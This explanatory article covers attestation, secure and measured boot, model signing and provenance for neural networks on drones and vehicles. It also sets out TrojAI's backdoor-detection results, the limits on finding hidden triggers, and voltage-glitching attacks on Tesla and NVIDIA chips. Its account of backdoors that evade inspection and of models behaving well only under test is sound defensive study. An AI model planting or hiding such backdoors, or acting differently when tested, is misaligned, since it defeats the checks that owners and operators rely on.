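# Securing AI embedded in drones, aircraft, cars and sensors: attestation and model integrity

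## What a known good state is and how a device proves it

Many drones, cars, aircraft and cameras now carry a small computer that runs a neural network, and the network's output can steer the machine. Attestation and model integrity are the part of computer security that deals with whether such a computer runs the model and software its makers approved, and how someone can check this remotely. In the strict sense, attestation is a device's signed evidence about its own state, which goes to a party that decides whether to trust the device. The methods come from ordinary computing, where a bank's server, for example, can reject a machine whose state it cannot confirm.

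### One drone and its approved state

A small drone might use the VOXL 2, a flight computer made by ModalAI. The board weighs 16 grams and measures 70 by 36 millimetres, according to *ModalAI VOXL 2*, a page from the open-source autopilot project PX4. It can run an object detector, a neural network that takes a camera frame and returns boxes with labels such as "person" or "car". The detector's output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, which are stored in a single file.

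The drone's known good state is the exact hardware identity, firmware, software, configuration and weights that someone has tested and approved. Six things have to be right:

- the chip, which must be the Qualcomm processor on the board that the operator registered, and not a substitute;
- the firmware, the low-level code that runs first when the power comes on;
- the operating system, which is system image 1.8.08 in the release of 1 October 2026, as ModalAI's *SDK 1.6 release notes* (2026) record;
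- the inference program, which loads the network and feeds it camera frames;
- the configuration file, which names the weights file, the list of labels, the camera and the way to scale pixel values;
- the weights file itself.

The configuration is easy to overlook. ModalAI's *Deep Learning on VOXL 2's GPU and NPU* warns that a wrong scaling setting makes the detector less accurate without producing an error message. Some of the state is not in any file. If the graphics processor cannot run the model, the inference program falls back to the ordinary processor, where the detector YOLOv5 needed 88 milliseconds a frame instead of 23 in ModalAI's tests on an older software version. A command can also switch the detector to another camera while it runs. In both cases, every file on the drone still matches its approved version.

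ModalAI's *VOXL SDK Configuration Management* defines an approved software state as a release that lists the exact version of every package and pairs the set with a system image. Staff test the combination on the bench and in flight before publishing it. Anyone can then audit a drone by comparing its installed versions with the published list. The list is a good record of what was approved, but matching versions are weak proof of what the drone is running. An intruder can alter a file without changing its version number, and a customer's own model, copied onto the board as a loose file, never enters the package list. A stronger check needs a number computed from the file's contents.

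### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the hash's bits. Nobody has yet found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A measurement is a hash, or another record of a component's state, taken for later comparison. The reference value is the measurement that the approved component should give.

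A hash does not show who made a file. ModalAI publishes hashes of its installers so that customers can check what they download. This works well for detecting damaged downloads, but an intruder who controls the download page can replace both the installer and its hash. ModalAI also uses an older hash function, MD5. Researchers showed in 2004 how to construct two files with the same MD5 hash, although constructing a file that matches one somebody else has already published remains impractical.

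Digital signatures are used to check where a file came from. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. Model signing applies this method to a model's weights. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so a device that checks signatures also needs a rule about which versions it may run.

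### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Code fixed in the chip starts a bootloader, the bootloader starts the operating system, and the operating system starts everything else. In secure boot, each stage checks the next stage's signature and runs that stage only if the signature is valid. The chain begins with the root of trust, which is the hardware or fixed code that every later check assumes is correct.

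Secure boot works only if the device's maker turns it on and signs the software. In *VOXL2 Flashing upstream kernel v5 or v6 using ModalAI Device Tree*, a customer, dsupplee, asked whether the VOXL 2 would accept unsigned system images, and a ModalAI moderator replied that the board's images were unsigned. The thread is undated, and current boards may differ. In 2026, the drone-swarm company Vectraswarm asked ModalAI in *VOXL 2 / QRB5165* whether production boards verify signatures along the whole boot chain, but the thread has no reply.

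Measured boot records what the computer loaded so that someone else can judge it, but does not block anything. The record needs a place that later software cannot rewrite. On many computers this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security unit that began as a separate chip and now often sits inside the main processor. It keeps signing keys and a set of registers. Software can change a register only by extending it, which means mixing a new measurement into the old value. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that no later program can take a measurement out again, because the mixing uses a one-way hash.

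Secure boot works without a radio link because the device itself makes the decision, but it tells a distant operator little. Measured boot gives the operator an exact account of what the device loaded, but it doesn't stop a tampered device from running. Designers often combine the two.

### The register chain worked by hand

The rule for extending a register is short:

new register = hash(old register joined to hash of next component)

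Real registers use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand. A toy hash shows the same mechanism. It treats each file as a number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the operating system is 5831, the inference program is 7204, and the weights file is 124075, formed by joining its three weights, 12, 40 and 75. The register starts at 00.

| Stage | Component | Its hash | Old register joined to hash | New register |
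|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operating system, 5831 | 11 | 0011 | 11 |
| 2 | Inference program, 7204 | 26 | 1126 | 59 |
| 3 | Approved weights, 124075 | 12 | 5912 | 92 |
| 3, altered | Weights 12, 41, 75, or 124175 | 15 | 5915 | 95 |

One weight has changed from 40 to 41, so the final register holds 95 instead of the reference value of 92. The final value also depends on the order of the files. If the inference program came before the operating system, the same three approved files would produce 85.

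An attacker could defeat the toy hash by installing the weights 12, 41 and 72, which also leave a remainder of 12 and so still produce 92. Such a match is easy to find because the toy hash has only 97 possible values. The security of the chain depends on using a hash such as SHA-256, whose 2²⁵⁶ possible values make finding a match infeasible.

The proof also depends on which component takes each measurement. In the example, the bootloader measures the operating system, the operating system measures the inference program, and the inference program measures the weights, each before handing over control or loading the file. The hash of an altered inference program is therefore recorded before the program runs. The program could then record a false hash for the weights, but the register would already hold the wrong value from stage 2, and no further extension could correct it.

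The final value alone shows only a match or a mismatch, which is little help in finding a fault. Firmware therefore keeps an event log alongside the registers, as TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* describes for PC-type machines. The party checking the device recalculates the final value from the log, confirms that it matches the register, and then examines each entry separately. The logs are long. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows one from an ordinary Ubuntu computer with 136 entries.

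A boot chain usually ends at the operating system, so it doesn't cover the model's weights file unless someone adds that step. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can do this by hashing chosen files when a program opens them. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to stop sensitive programs whose hash differs from the required one.

### Sending the evidence to someone who can judge it

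An operator can trust a register value from a drone only if it arrives in a form that an intruder could not have forged. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, describes this exchange in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document names each party by its role. The attester, here the drone's computer, produces evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values. The relying party, which could be the ground station that permits take-off, acts on the verdict. A reference value provider, usually the manufacturer, supplies the approved measurements. An endorser, often also the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, for example with a certificate for a key that exists only inside the chip.

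One round for the drone could run as follows:

1. The ground station asks for a check, and the verifier sends the drone a nonce, a fresh random number.
2. The security hardware on the drone signs the nonce together with the register values, and the drone returns this evidence with its event log.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the endorser's certificate, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, recalculates the registers from the log and compares the entries with the reference values.
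4. The verifier signs a result, and the ground station decides under its own policy whether to allow the flight, restrict it or keep the drone on the ground.

Without the nonce, an intruder could record the evidence from a healthy drone and send it again after altering the weights. The protection is narrower than it looks. A matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the evidence after the verifier chose the number, but the measurements inside may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues give a way to bound their age:

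age of measurement ≤ (time from sending the nonce to judging the evidence) + (time from measuring to signing)

If a drone measured its model weights at start-up 40 minutes ago and the exchange took two seconds, the signature is at most two seconds old, but the measurement is just over 40 minutes old. A verifier that accepts nothing older than five minutes should reject the measurement. The 40-minute figure comes from the drone's own clock, so the calculation only works if the verifier trusts the part of the drone that reports it.

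The ground station does not need to contact the verifier when it decides whether to trust the drone. In the RFC's passport model, the drone obtains a signed result in advance, stores it and can present it until it expires. This suits a machine that will lose its connection, but the result can become outdated during the flight. The RFC defines roles and messages but no data format. As of early 2026, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed its common format for reference values as a draft.

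Thomas and colleagues stress that evidence from start-up also misses any attack on a running system, especially one that goes a long time between restarts. The gap between check and use is the time after a check in which a component can change, before or during its use. Alexander, Petz and colleagues, in *Predictable and Scalable Remote Attestation*, found this gap even between the time their system hashed a program and the time the program started. Repeated measurement, or continuous attestation, narrows the gap. Attestation reduced performance by about 1.3% on the test system of Thomas and colleagues, a gateway that filters email between two networks, though a mail gateway does not have to finish processing a frame every few milliseconds.

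### Trusted execution environments

If the operating system held the signing key and took the measurements, an intruder who controlled it could sign false measurements. Designers therefore move these tasks elsewhere, sometimes into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. A TEE can also protect the model. Birkholz and colleagues describe a use in which the manufacturer ships the model encrypted and releases the key only after the device has passed attestation.

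How much isolation helps depends on the attacker. Birkholz and colleagues rate the protection of signing keys as minimal when the operating system separates them and moderate when a TEE does. Only specialised hardware gives high protection, which covers attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or read secrets from its electrical behaviour. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* and report that many studies have found ways around the isolation. Isolation also does not fix flaws in the software running inside it. Thomas and colleagues note that a Linux system inside a TEE is as vulnerable to malicious input as one outside.

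Running a detector inside the TEE can also slow it down. If the TEE covers only the ordinary processor, the detector can't use the graphics processor, and each frame takes almost four times as long, by ModalAI's figures for YOLOv5. Some boards may not let customers run their own programs in the TEE at all. Vectraswarm also asked ModalAI whether the VOXL 2 allows this.

### How vehicles differ from data centres

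Unlike the machines in a data centre, which are behind locked doors and belong to the operator, a vehicle may belong to the person who wants to alter it or be captured by an enemy. In July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times, describes unencrypted data that investigators read from a computer module of the type that Ukrainian experts had recovered from other Russian drones. The data included images of the terrain and code that listed the kinds of object the system should recognise and attack. Attestation does not stop a captor from reading such data. Capture threatens attestation itself only if the captor can extract the signing key, because any other computer could then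 pose as the drone.

Radio links drop, often because of jamming. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Ukraine developed drones with machine vision partly because jamming was cutting drones off from their operators. The drones that depend most on their onboard model therefore often cannot reach a verifier.

A camera at 30 frames a second delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, so a detector that takes 23 milliseconds leaves 10 for everything else that must run in sequence. The inference program can overlap some of this work, but a security check on the same processor still competes with the detector. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that limits on size, weight and power also keep many conventional defences off small drones.

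Cars and aircraft stay in service for decades, while a data centre replaces its processors after a few years. A vehicle's keys, hash functions and lists of reference values have to last as long as it does or be safely replaceable. ModalAI partly meets this need by keeping its earlier releases online so that owners can restore an old configuration.

When a server fails a check, an operator can disconnect it and repair it. RFC 9334 also describes a watchdog, a timer in protected hardware that forces a restart if no fresh proof of health arrives. On a drone in flight, that restart would switch off the detector, and a jammed radio would be enough to trigger it. Sharifi and colleagues list hovering, flying home and landing as planned responses to a lost control link. Each is safe in some places and dangerous in others, and flying home relies on the computer that has just failed its check.

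### Four questions about a model

People use the word "integrity" for several different things, and a method that settles one of them may leave the rest open.

Is this the approved file? A hash, a signature or the register chain answers that, provided the chain reaches as far as the weights.

The inference program copies the model's weights from storage into working memory and uses the copy. An accident or attack can cause a bit flip, a change to one binary digit, in that copy. This doesn't change the stored file or its hash, so it can be detected only by checking the memory itself.

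The VOXL 2 sends each detection as a record containing a time, a frame number, a label, confidence scores and the corners of a box. The record has no field for the model's hash or a signature, so a program that receives it cannot tell whether the approved detector or some other software wrote it. Proving that the approved detector produced the output requires either a signature from a key that only the approved state can use or a mathematical proof of the computation.

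Attestation answers at most the first three questions. It cannot establish whether the approved model was sound, a limit reflected in RFC 9334's reference to a good state "for some value of 'good'". If the approved weights contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, every hash will still match and every signature will be valid. These checks also pass during adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the scene or the image so that an intact network misreads it. Roughly a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed covered adversarial attacks, but they found no defence papers that addressed them.

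## Approving the reference model: signatures, provenance and backdoor tests

Attestation compares a device with a reference value, so someone first has to choose the file that the value comes from. For a drone's detector, this means approving one set of weights for flight, recording exactly which bytes the approval covers, and giving every drone a way to recognise them. Signatures work well for the last two steps. Deciding whether to approve the weights is much harder, because a network often has millions of them and nobody can read them as they would read a program.

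### What a model signature covers

In April 2025 Google announced the first stable version of an open-source library for signing models. It developed the library with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer, within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the OMS signature format.

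A model usually consists of several files. The signing program hashes each one and writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash. It then signs the manifest. For the drone's detector, the manifest might list the weights, the labels and the configuration file. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's files stay unchanged.

Signing the list as a whole prevents an intruder from mixing files from different releases, which separate signatures would allow. Suppose two releases of a detector order their labels differently, so that output 0 means "person" in one and "car" in the other. If the developer had signed each file separately, an intruder could pair the new weights with the old labels, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) lists this among the drawbacks of signing file by file. In its demonstration,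 deleting the configuration file of a signed language model causes verification to fail, even though the weights are intact.

The manifest covers only the model's directory, so the inference program and the operating system need their own signatures or measurements. A signature leaves the weights readable, so a product that must keep them secret also has to encrypt them.

### Keys, offline checks and revocation

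A developer can sign with an ordinary private key, a certificate, or a key held in a hardware token. The library's default is Sigstore, a set of signing services, so developers don't have to guard a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training system proves its identity through an existing login and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log where entries can be added but not changed. A company that watches the log can notice if an insider signs a model in its name.

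A drone can check a signature without a radio link if it already stores the developer's public key or certificate. For Sigstore, it needs the service's root keys and the name of the identity allowed to sign. The Sigstore signature file includes the short-lived certificate and proof that the log contains the entry, so the check still works long after the certificate has expired. The drone verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes its own files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest.

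NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has customers check a model's signature using local copies of the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate. Customers download both the model and the certificate from NVIDIA. A drone maker would do better to install the certificate at the factory, so that an intruder who later takes over the download can't replace it.

Withdrawing trust from a stolen key is harder. Neither the introduction by Maruseac and colleagues nor the library's package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes a procedure for it. Short-lived certificates reduce the problem because they leave no lasting key to steal. But an attacker who briefly takes over the signing identity can still sign a model, and that signature stays valid afterwards. For long-lived keys, the usual remedy is a revocation list, a signed list of certificates that devices must no longer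 accept. A drone that receives a new list only at its monthly service could accept a thief's models for up to a month. The same update could list the hashes of withdrawn models, so that devices could also reject a properly signed model later found to be faulty.

Adoption has started with the companies behind the project. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and HiddenLayer names Google's model library Kaggle as another adopter. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes how the company now also uses the format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. The project's software library was still labelled "alpha" in version 1.1.1, released in October 2025, although Google had called version 1.0 stable.

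A signed catalogue protects a device only if something checks the signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the signature each time someone uses the model, including as the starting point for another model. In practice, this step is easy to skip. For example, NVIDIA's ready-made inference containers compare checksums automatically, but the customer has to verify the signature separately.

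### Signed claims about tests and origin

A signature on the weights shows who released them, but not how they were trained or tested. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes adding this information as signed claims, each bound to the model's hash. The paper is about large language models, but the method would work equally well for a drone's detector.

Training claims record the datasets, the code version, the software environment, the main training settings, the type of processor and the hashes of the logs and output files. Release claims cover the model's identity and file format, any code packaged with the weights, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs. Because each claim contains the model's hash, nobody can move a good test result from one model to another.

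The release claims go into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what a model was built from. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned images, a manufacturer can use the inventory to find every model trained on that dataset. Sharif points out in an internet draft that the common inventory formats describe a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. The signature therefore has to come from elsewhere, and Tan and colleagues use Sigstore to provide it.

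A program they call a promotion gate then checks the claims and allows, quarantines or blocks the model before it enters a trusted system. In their example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a file format that can run code as it loads. The gate scans the file, quarantines it and records which evidence is missing. The team can then obtain that evidence or repackage the model in a safe format. An organisation with a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspect files, can also load the model there and block it if the model tries to open network connections.

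Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well the gate works or how much it slows a release. A more basic limit is that a signature proves who made a claim but not whether it is true. The reliability of a signed claim that a detector found 94% of the people in the test images still depends on the tester's honesty and choice of images.

### The tested file and the deployed file

Developers usually train a detector with 32-bit numbers and then reduce its weights to 8 bits, a step called quantization, so that it runs faster on a small chip. A signed 8-bit number can hold only whole values from −128 to 127. The conversion therefore chooses a scale and rounds:

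stored integer = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

A toy detector with three weights reports a person when its score reaches 0.5. Its largest weight is 1.270, so a scale of 1.270 ÷ 127 = 0.01 maps that weight to the integer 127. A camera frame gives the inputs 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the score is the sum of each weight multiplied by its input.

| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Score | Result |
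|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, 32-bit | 1.270 | −0.396 | 0.064 | 0.501 | Person |
| Stored integers | 127 | −40 | 6 | | |
| Deployed, 8-bit | 1.27 | −0.40 | 0.06 | 0.495 | Nothing |

Rounding has changed the score by only 0.006, but the drone now misses a person whom the tested version found. Real detectors have far more weights, and their rounding errors partly cancel out, so average accuracy often falls only slightly. Rounding can still change the result in borderline cases, such as a distant or half-hidden person.

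A compiler then rearranges the network for the drone's chip, for example by merging layers. The resulting file has a different hash from the one the testers examined, so the signature on the 32-bit model cannot verify it. Quantization is also one of the stages at which, according to Sharif, someone can tamper with or substitute a model. Researchers have built backdoors that are inactive in the 32-bit weights and work only after the reduction to 8 bits, so testing the original model cannot rule out a backdoor in the 8-bit version.

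The file to validate and sign is therefore the compiled one, tested on the same type of chip and with the same configuration as the drone's. Its hash becomes the reference value. The 32-bit model is still worth signing, because developers will convert it again for the next chip. A signed claim can link the two files by recording both hashes, the converter's version and settings, and any sample images used to choose the scales. If the converter always produces the same bytes from the same inputs, an auditor can repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

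Some software compiles the model on the device itself when it first starts. The compiled model may then vary with the driver version, so a single reference value may not match it on every drone. Compiling at the factory avoids this problem. NVIDIA's signing example verifies DashCamNet, a detector for dashboard cameras, in the exchange format ONNX. The signature doesn't cover compiled versions, so a vehicle maker that compiles the file for its own processor has to test and sign the result again.

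### How TrojAI tested backdoor detectors

A manufacturer can sign the right file and still approve a backdoored model. Google says in its announcement that signing lets users trust a model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If someone has poisoned the training data, the developer will sign the backdoor with the rest of the model.

TrojAI, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, was the largest public test of whether buyers can find such backdoors. It began in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) presents its results. The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from an outside developer and cannot inspect the training process.

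The evaluators, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with nine billion weights. Each round covered one kind of task and usually had three sets of models. Research teams received a training set and wrote programs that estimated the probability that a model had a backdoor. NIST used offline machines to run these programs on a hidden test set, and used a third set to check for overfitting. Later rounds released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

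Backdoors in object detectors are the most relevant to drones. A trigger could make a detector mislabel an object, misplace its bounding box, report an object that isn't there or miss one that is. In one example, the detector finds every zebra in a herd except the one with a small patch on it. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this unless its images included the patch.

Most successful programs used one of two methods. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably forces a wrong answer, and flags the model as suspect if it finds one. Weight analysis calculates statistics from the model's weights, without running the model, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or backdoored.

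The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best trigger-inversion result Reese and colleagues list for each of seven rounds, along with one team's weight-analysis results where the paper reports them.

| Round | Models in hidden test set | Trigger inversion, AUC | Weight analysis, AUC |
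|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | |

These are good results for a problem that had hardly any literature when the programme began, but they are less useful for judging a single purchase than they seem. A program with an AUC of about 0.96 might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. Suppose a buyer screens 10,000 models, of which ten have backdoors. The program catches nine, but it also flags 999 clean models, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Passing the test still lowers the chance of a backdoor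 from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000, provided the attacker uses the kind of backdoor the program was built to find.

That condition often failed. When the evaluators ran programs from one image round on models from other rounds, several programs did much worse. Trigger inversion usually assumes a small, consistent trigger, and a colour filter over the whole image breaks that assumption. Some clean models also caused false alarms throughout the programme, because they had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which created weaknesses that looked like backdoors.

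The perfect scores for language models come from a test set of only 12 models with fixed trigger phrases. The evaluators later tried the four best programs on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the lowest score fell to about the level of guessing. BAIT, a method from one of the competing teams, averaged an AUC of 0.98 in a larger trial of 125 language models. Reese and colleagues still call backdoors in today's large language models an unsolved problem, because the possible triggers now include abstract topics and the course of a conversation.

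Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it removed by the share of normal accuracy it kept. The best listed repair for image classifiers, which uses a second network to correct the first one's internal values as it runs, scored 0.97. For language models, the best score on the leaderboard shown in the report was about 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that no repair can guarantee a clean model. A repaired model is also a new artefact, so it needs fresh tests, a new signature and a new reference value.

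### Whether anyone can show that a model is sound

Opinions differ on how far better tests could close this gap, and Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* is pessimistic about current methods. It notes that arms inspectors could use neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one, whereas a model's weights give no outward sign of whether it will disobey an order. A model could behave well throughout testing, just as malware can stay inactive in a sandbox.

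TrojAI's results show that many backdoors leave traces in a model's weights, and that a program can find these traces without knowing the trigger. Inspection works even better when the buyer also has the clean model the developer started from, because the backdoor then shows up in the difference between the two. Many embedded detectors start from public models, so this comparison is often possible.

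The sceptics have a stronger case in theory. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor in any model so that someone who can only query it cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the clean version. Someone who inspects the network might still notice the added components. But for one simple family of networks, the researchers built a backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector with all the weights and training data. Nobody has shown that this second result extends to the detectors on drones, but it rules out any inspection method that works on every model.

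A TrojAI team at Indiana University Bloomington reached a related conclusion by measuring the statistical distance between a model's normal task and its backdoored one. In their idealised case, this distance cannot exceed the share of inputs that carry the trigger in the backdoored task. An attacker who makes the trigger rare therefore limits the difference a detector can find.

Even when a search for backdoors succeeds, the examiner may not be able to tell what the trigger is. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to recognise triggers that programs had reconstructed from a backdoored image classifier. In the reconstructions entered by TrojAI's evaluators, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 17% recognised a strawberry patch and 5% a wood-grain texture.

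For now, testing and inspection can make a backdoor less likely but cannot prove that there is none. Integrity checks are still useful because they extend the test results from the file in the laboratory to every device whose hash matches. An attacker then has to compromise the model before approval, when testers still have a chance to catch the backdoor. If they miss it, it will reach the whole fleet, but if it is discovered later, the operator can use the attestation records to find every drone that runs the model and replace the model.

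## Start-up checks on two vehicle computers: Tesla Autopilot and NVIDIA Jetson

A signed and approved model protects a vehicle only if the vehicle's computer can't run anything else. Tesla's driving computer and NVIDIA's Jetson, a small computer for robots and drones, both use secure boot to enforce this. Researchers have bypassed the checks on both, each time with physical access to the device. On Tesla's computer, they disturbed the power supply until the chip's first check malfunctioned. On the Jetson, the signature checks worked, but a trusted start-up script ran text from a settings file as commands.

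### From read-only code to the main processor

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, runs camera images through neural networks and can steer and brake the car. From 2016, its computer used an NVIDIA chip. Tesla then switched to two chips of its own design per computer, first in Hardware 3 (2019) and then in Hardware 4 (2023).

Three researchers at TU Berlin and an independent colleague worked out how Hardware 4 starts. As Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, describe it, each chip has a main processor, a neural accelerator and several smaller processors, including one for security and one for safety. The security processor starts first:

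1. It runs code fixed in the chip, which loads Tesla's root certificate from a separate memory chip, hashes it and compares the result with a stored hash.
2. The root certificate vouches for an issuing authority, which vouches for the key that signs firmware. The fixed code follows these links and uses the last key to verify the first bootloader.
3. That bootloader verifies a second one, which verifies the software for the safety processor and the main processor.
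4. The main processor starts Linux, and Autopilot runs on top of it.

Every step after the first depends on the fixed code comparing the certificate's hash with a stored hash. Anyone who has the board can rewrite the separate memory chip, including the certificate. Tesla's design accounts for this, because the fixed code should reject any certificate whose hash doesn't match.

### How the weights reach the accelerator

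Tesla also keeps its weights secret, using a second chain of steps that begins at its servers. The car downloads the encrypted weights and requests the key separately. The server encrypts the key so that only that car's computer can decrypt it, and signs the message.

The safety processor checks the signature against a Tesla public key in its firmware. It then recovers the weight key with help from the security processor's cryptographic engine, the circuit that handles encryption and signing. The computer re-encrypts the weight key with a key tied to the chip and saves the encrypted copy for later use.

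To run Autopilot's neural networks, the main processor loads the encrypted weights into memory reserved for the neural accelerator. The safety processor unlocks the weight key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside that memory. The decrypted weights never leave it. Linux handles only the encrypted version, so an intruder who takes over Linux alone can't read the model.

The weak point is the weight key. Once unlocked, it sits in the safety processor's ordinary working memory, where software on that processor can read it. Tesla's design relies on that software always being Tesla's own.

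### One wrong comparison

Fault injection means pushing a chip outside its specified conditions to cause an error. An attacker can use a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or, most cheaply, a voltage glitch, which is a very short drop in the supply voltage. The chip may then corrupt a value or skip an instruction. If it skips the instruction that handles a failed check, it continues as if the check had passed.

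Kühnapfel and colleagues replaced Tesla's root certificate with their own and disturbed the chip during the comparison. When the glitch worked, the fixed code accepted the false certificate. Every later signature check could then run as designed, but with the researchers' keys in place of Tesla's. The protection failed because it relied on the assumption that code nobody can change will always execute as written.

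In a test on a single chip, they made 60,083 attempts at a rate of 33.38 a second, and 292 succeeded:

60,083 attempts ÷ 292 successes ≈ 206 attempts per success

206 attempts ÷ 33.38 attempts per second ≈ 6.2 seconds per success

Fewer than one attempt in 200 worked, but attempts are so quick that an attacker has about a 99% chance of success within 30 seconds, if the attempts are independent. A forced wait of one minute after every failure would raise the average time to success to only about three and a half hours, which is little trouble for someone who owns the car. These figures leave out the work of preparing the board, and other chips may respond differently.

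The method was not new either. After the same group presented its attack on Hardware 3, Keysight (2024) called the technique the most basic form of fault injection and judged that commercial equipment could easily repeat the result. Keysight sells test equipment, so it has some commercial interest in that view, but the attack on Hardware 4 supports it. Kühnapfel and colleagues had to remove more components from the newer board, but they otherwise used mostly the same attack and found no new countermeasures.

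### Which keys came out

Control of the start-up chain gave the researchers access to several keys, though not to all of them.

| Key | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Proves the computer's identity to Tesla's servers | Extractable |
| Weight encryption key | Decrypts the downloaded weights | Extractable |
| Storage key | Encrypts the computer's main storage | Uncertain |
| Chip root key and the chip's own encryption keys | Derive and protect other keys | Apparently safe |

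Only the keys that the hardware loads straight into key slots seem safe. Key slots are compartments in the cryptographic engine that let software use a key without reading it. The board key and the weight key pass through a processor's working memory, so anyone who controls that processor can copy them. Kühnapfel and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to use key slots wherever possible.

This advice only works if the engine's hardware prevents all software from reading the weight key. Tesla could rewrite its firmware to keep the key in a slot, but an attacker who controls the start-up chain doesn't have to run the new firmware.

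An attacker who has the weight key can decrypt the model and study it. Kühnapfel and colleagues point out that independent researchers could then look for adversarial attacks that work on it. A criminal could do the same, and cars that run the same weights would share any weakness. Kühnapfel's team did not report driving a car with altered weights.

### A flaw that stays in the chip

Tesla's earlier computers had a similar problem. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the Tegra X2, the NVIDIA chip in the Autopilot computers before Hardware 3. The chip also ran the entertainment systems of some Mercedes and Hyundai cars. A voltage glitch reopened a hidden loader that NVIDIA used for factory testing, and exposed the chip's start-up code and the keys for its later start-up stages. Once the researchers had found the right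 settings, the attack usually succeeded in less than two seconds.

Bittner and colleagues also considered attacks on a car that goes back on the road. The glitch affects only one start, so the next restart would load the approved software. However, a small circuit hidden on the board could repeat the glitch at every start, and the altered software could then imitate the original. Hobbyists already sold a circuit of this kind for the Nintendo Switch games console.

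NVIDIA reproduced the result and told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. For boards already in use, it suggested covering the sensitive parts with tough epoxy or metal shielding. This slows the attack, but an attacker who needs only one device could move the chip to a purpose-built board.

New chips can include sensors that detect sudden voltage changes and shut the chip down, and their start-up code can make each important decision twice, so that skipping one instruction is not enough to bypass it. Neither defence catches every fault, so Bittner and colleagues recommend using both. NVIDIA evidently knew of the software measures, because leaked start-up code for an improved version of the previous chip contained most of them, but the Tegra X2 did not.

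### Drones that carry a Jetson

The Jetson is a small module, containing an NVIDIA processor and its memory, that other companies build into their products. Skydio's data sheets list a Jetson Orin as the processor in its X10 camera drone (*X10 Data Sheet*) and in the X10D (*Datasheet Dock for X10D*). Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, uses the smaller Jetson Orin Nano Super in its fleet, according to The Robot Report. The Robot Report also quotes NVIDIA's figure of more than 10,000 companies shipping or developing products built on Jetson. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced a new entry-level model for robots and for delivery and inspection drones.

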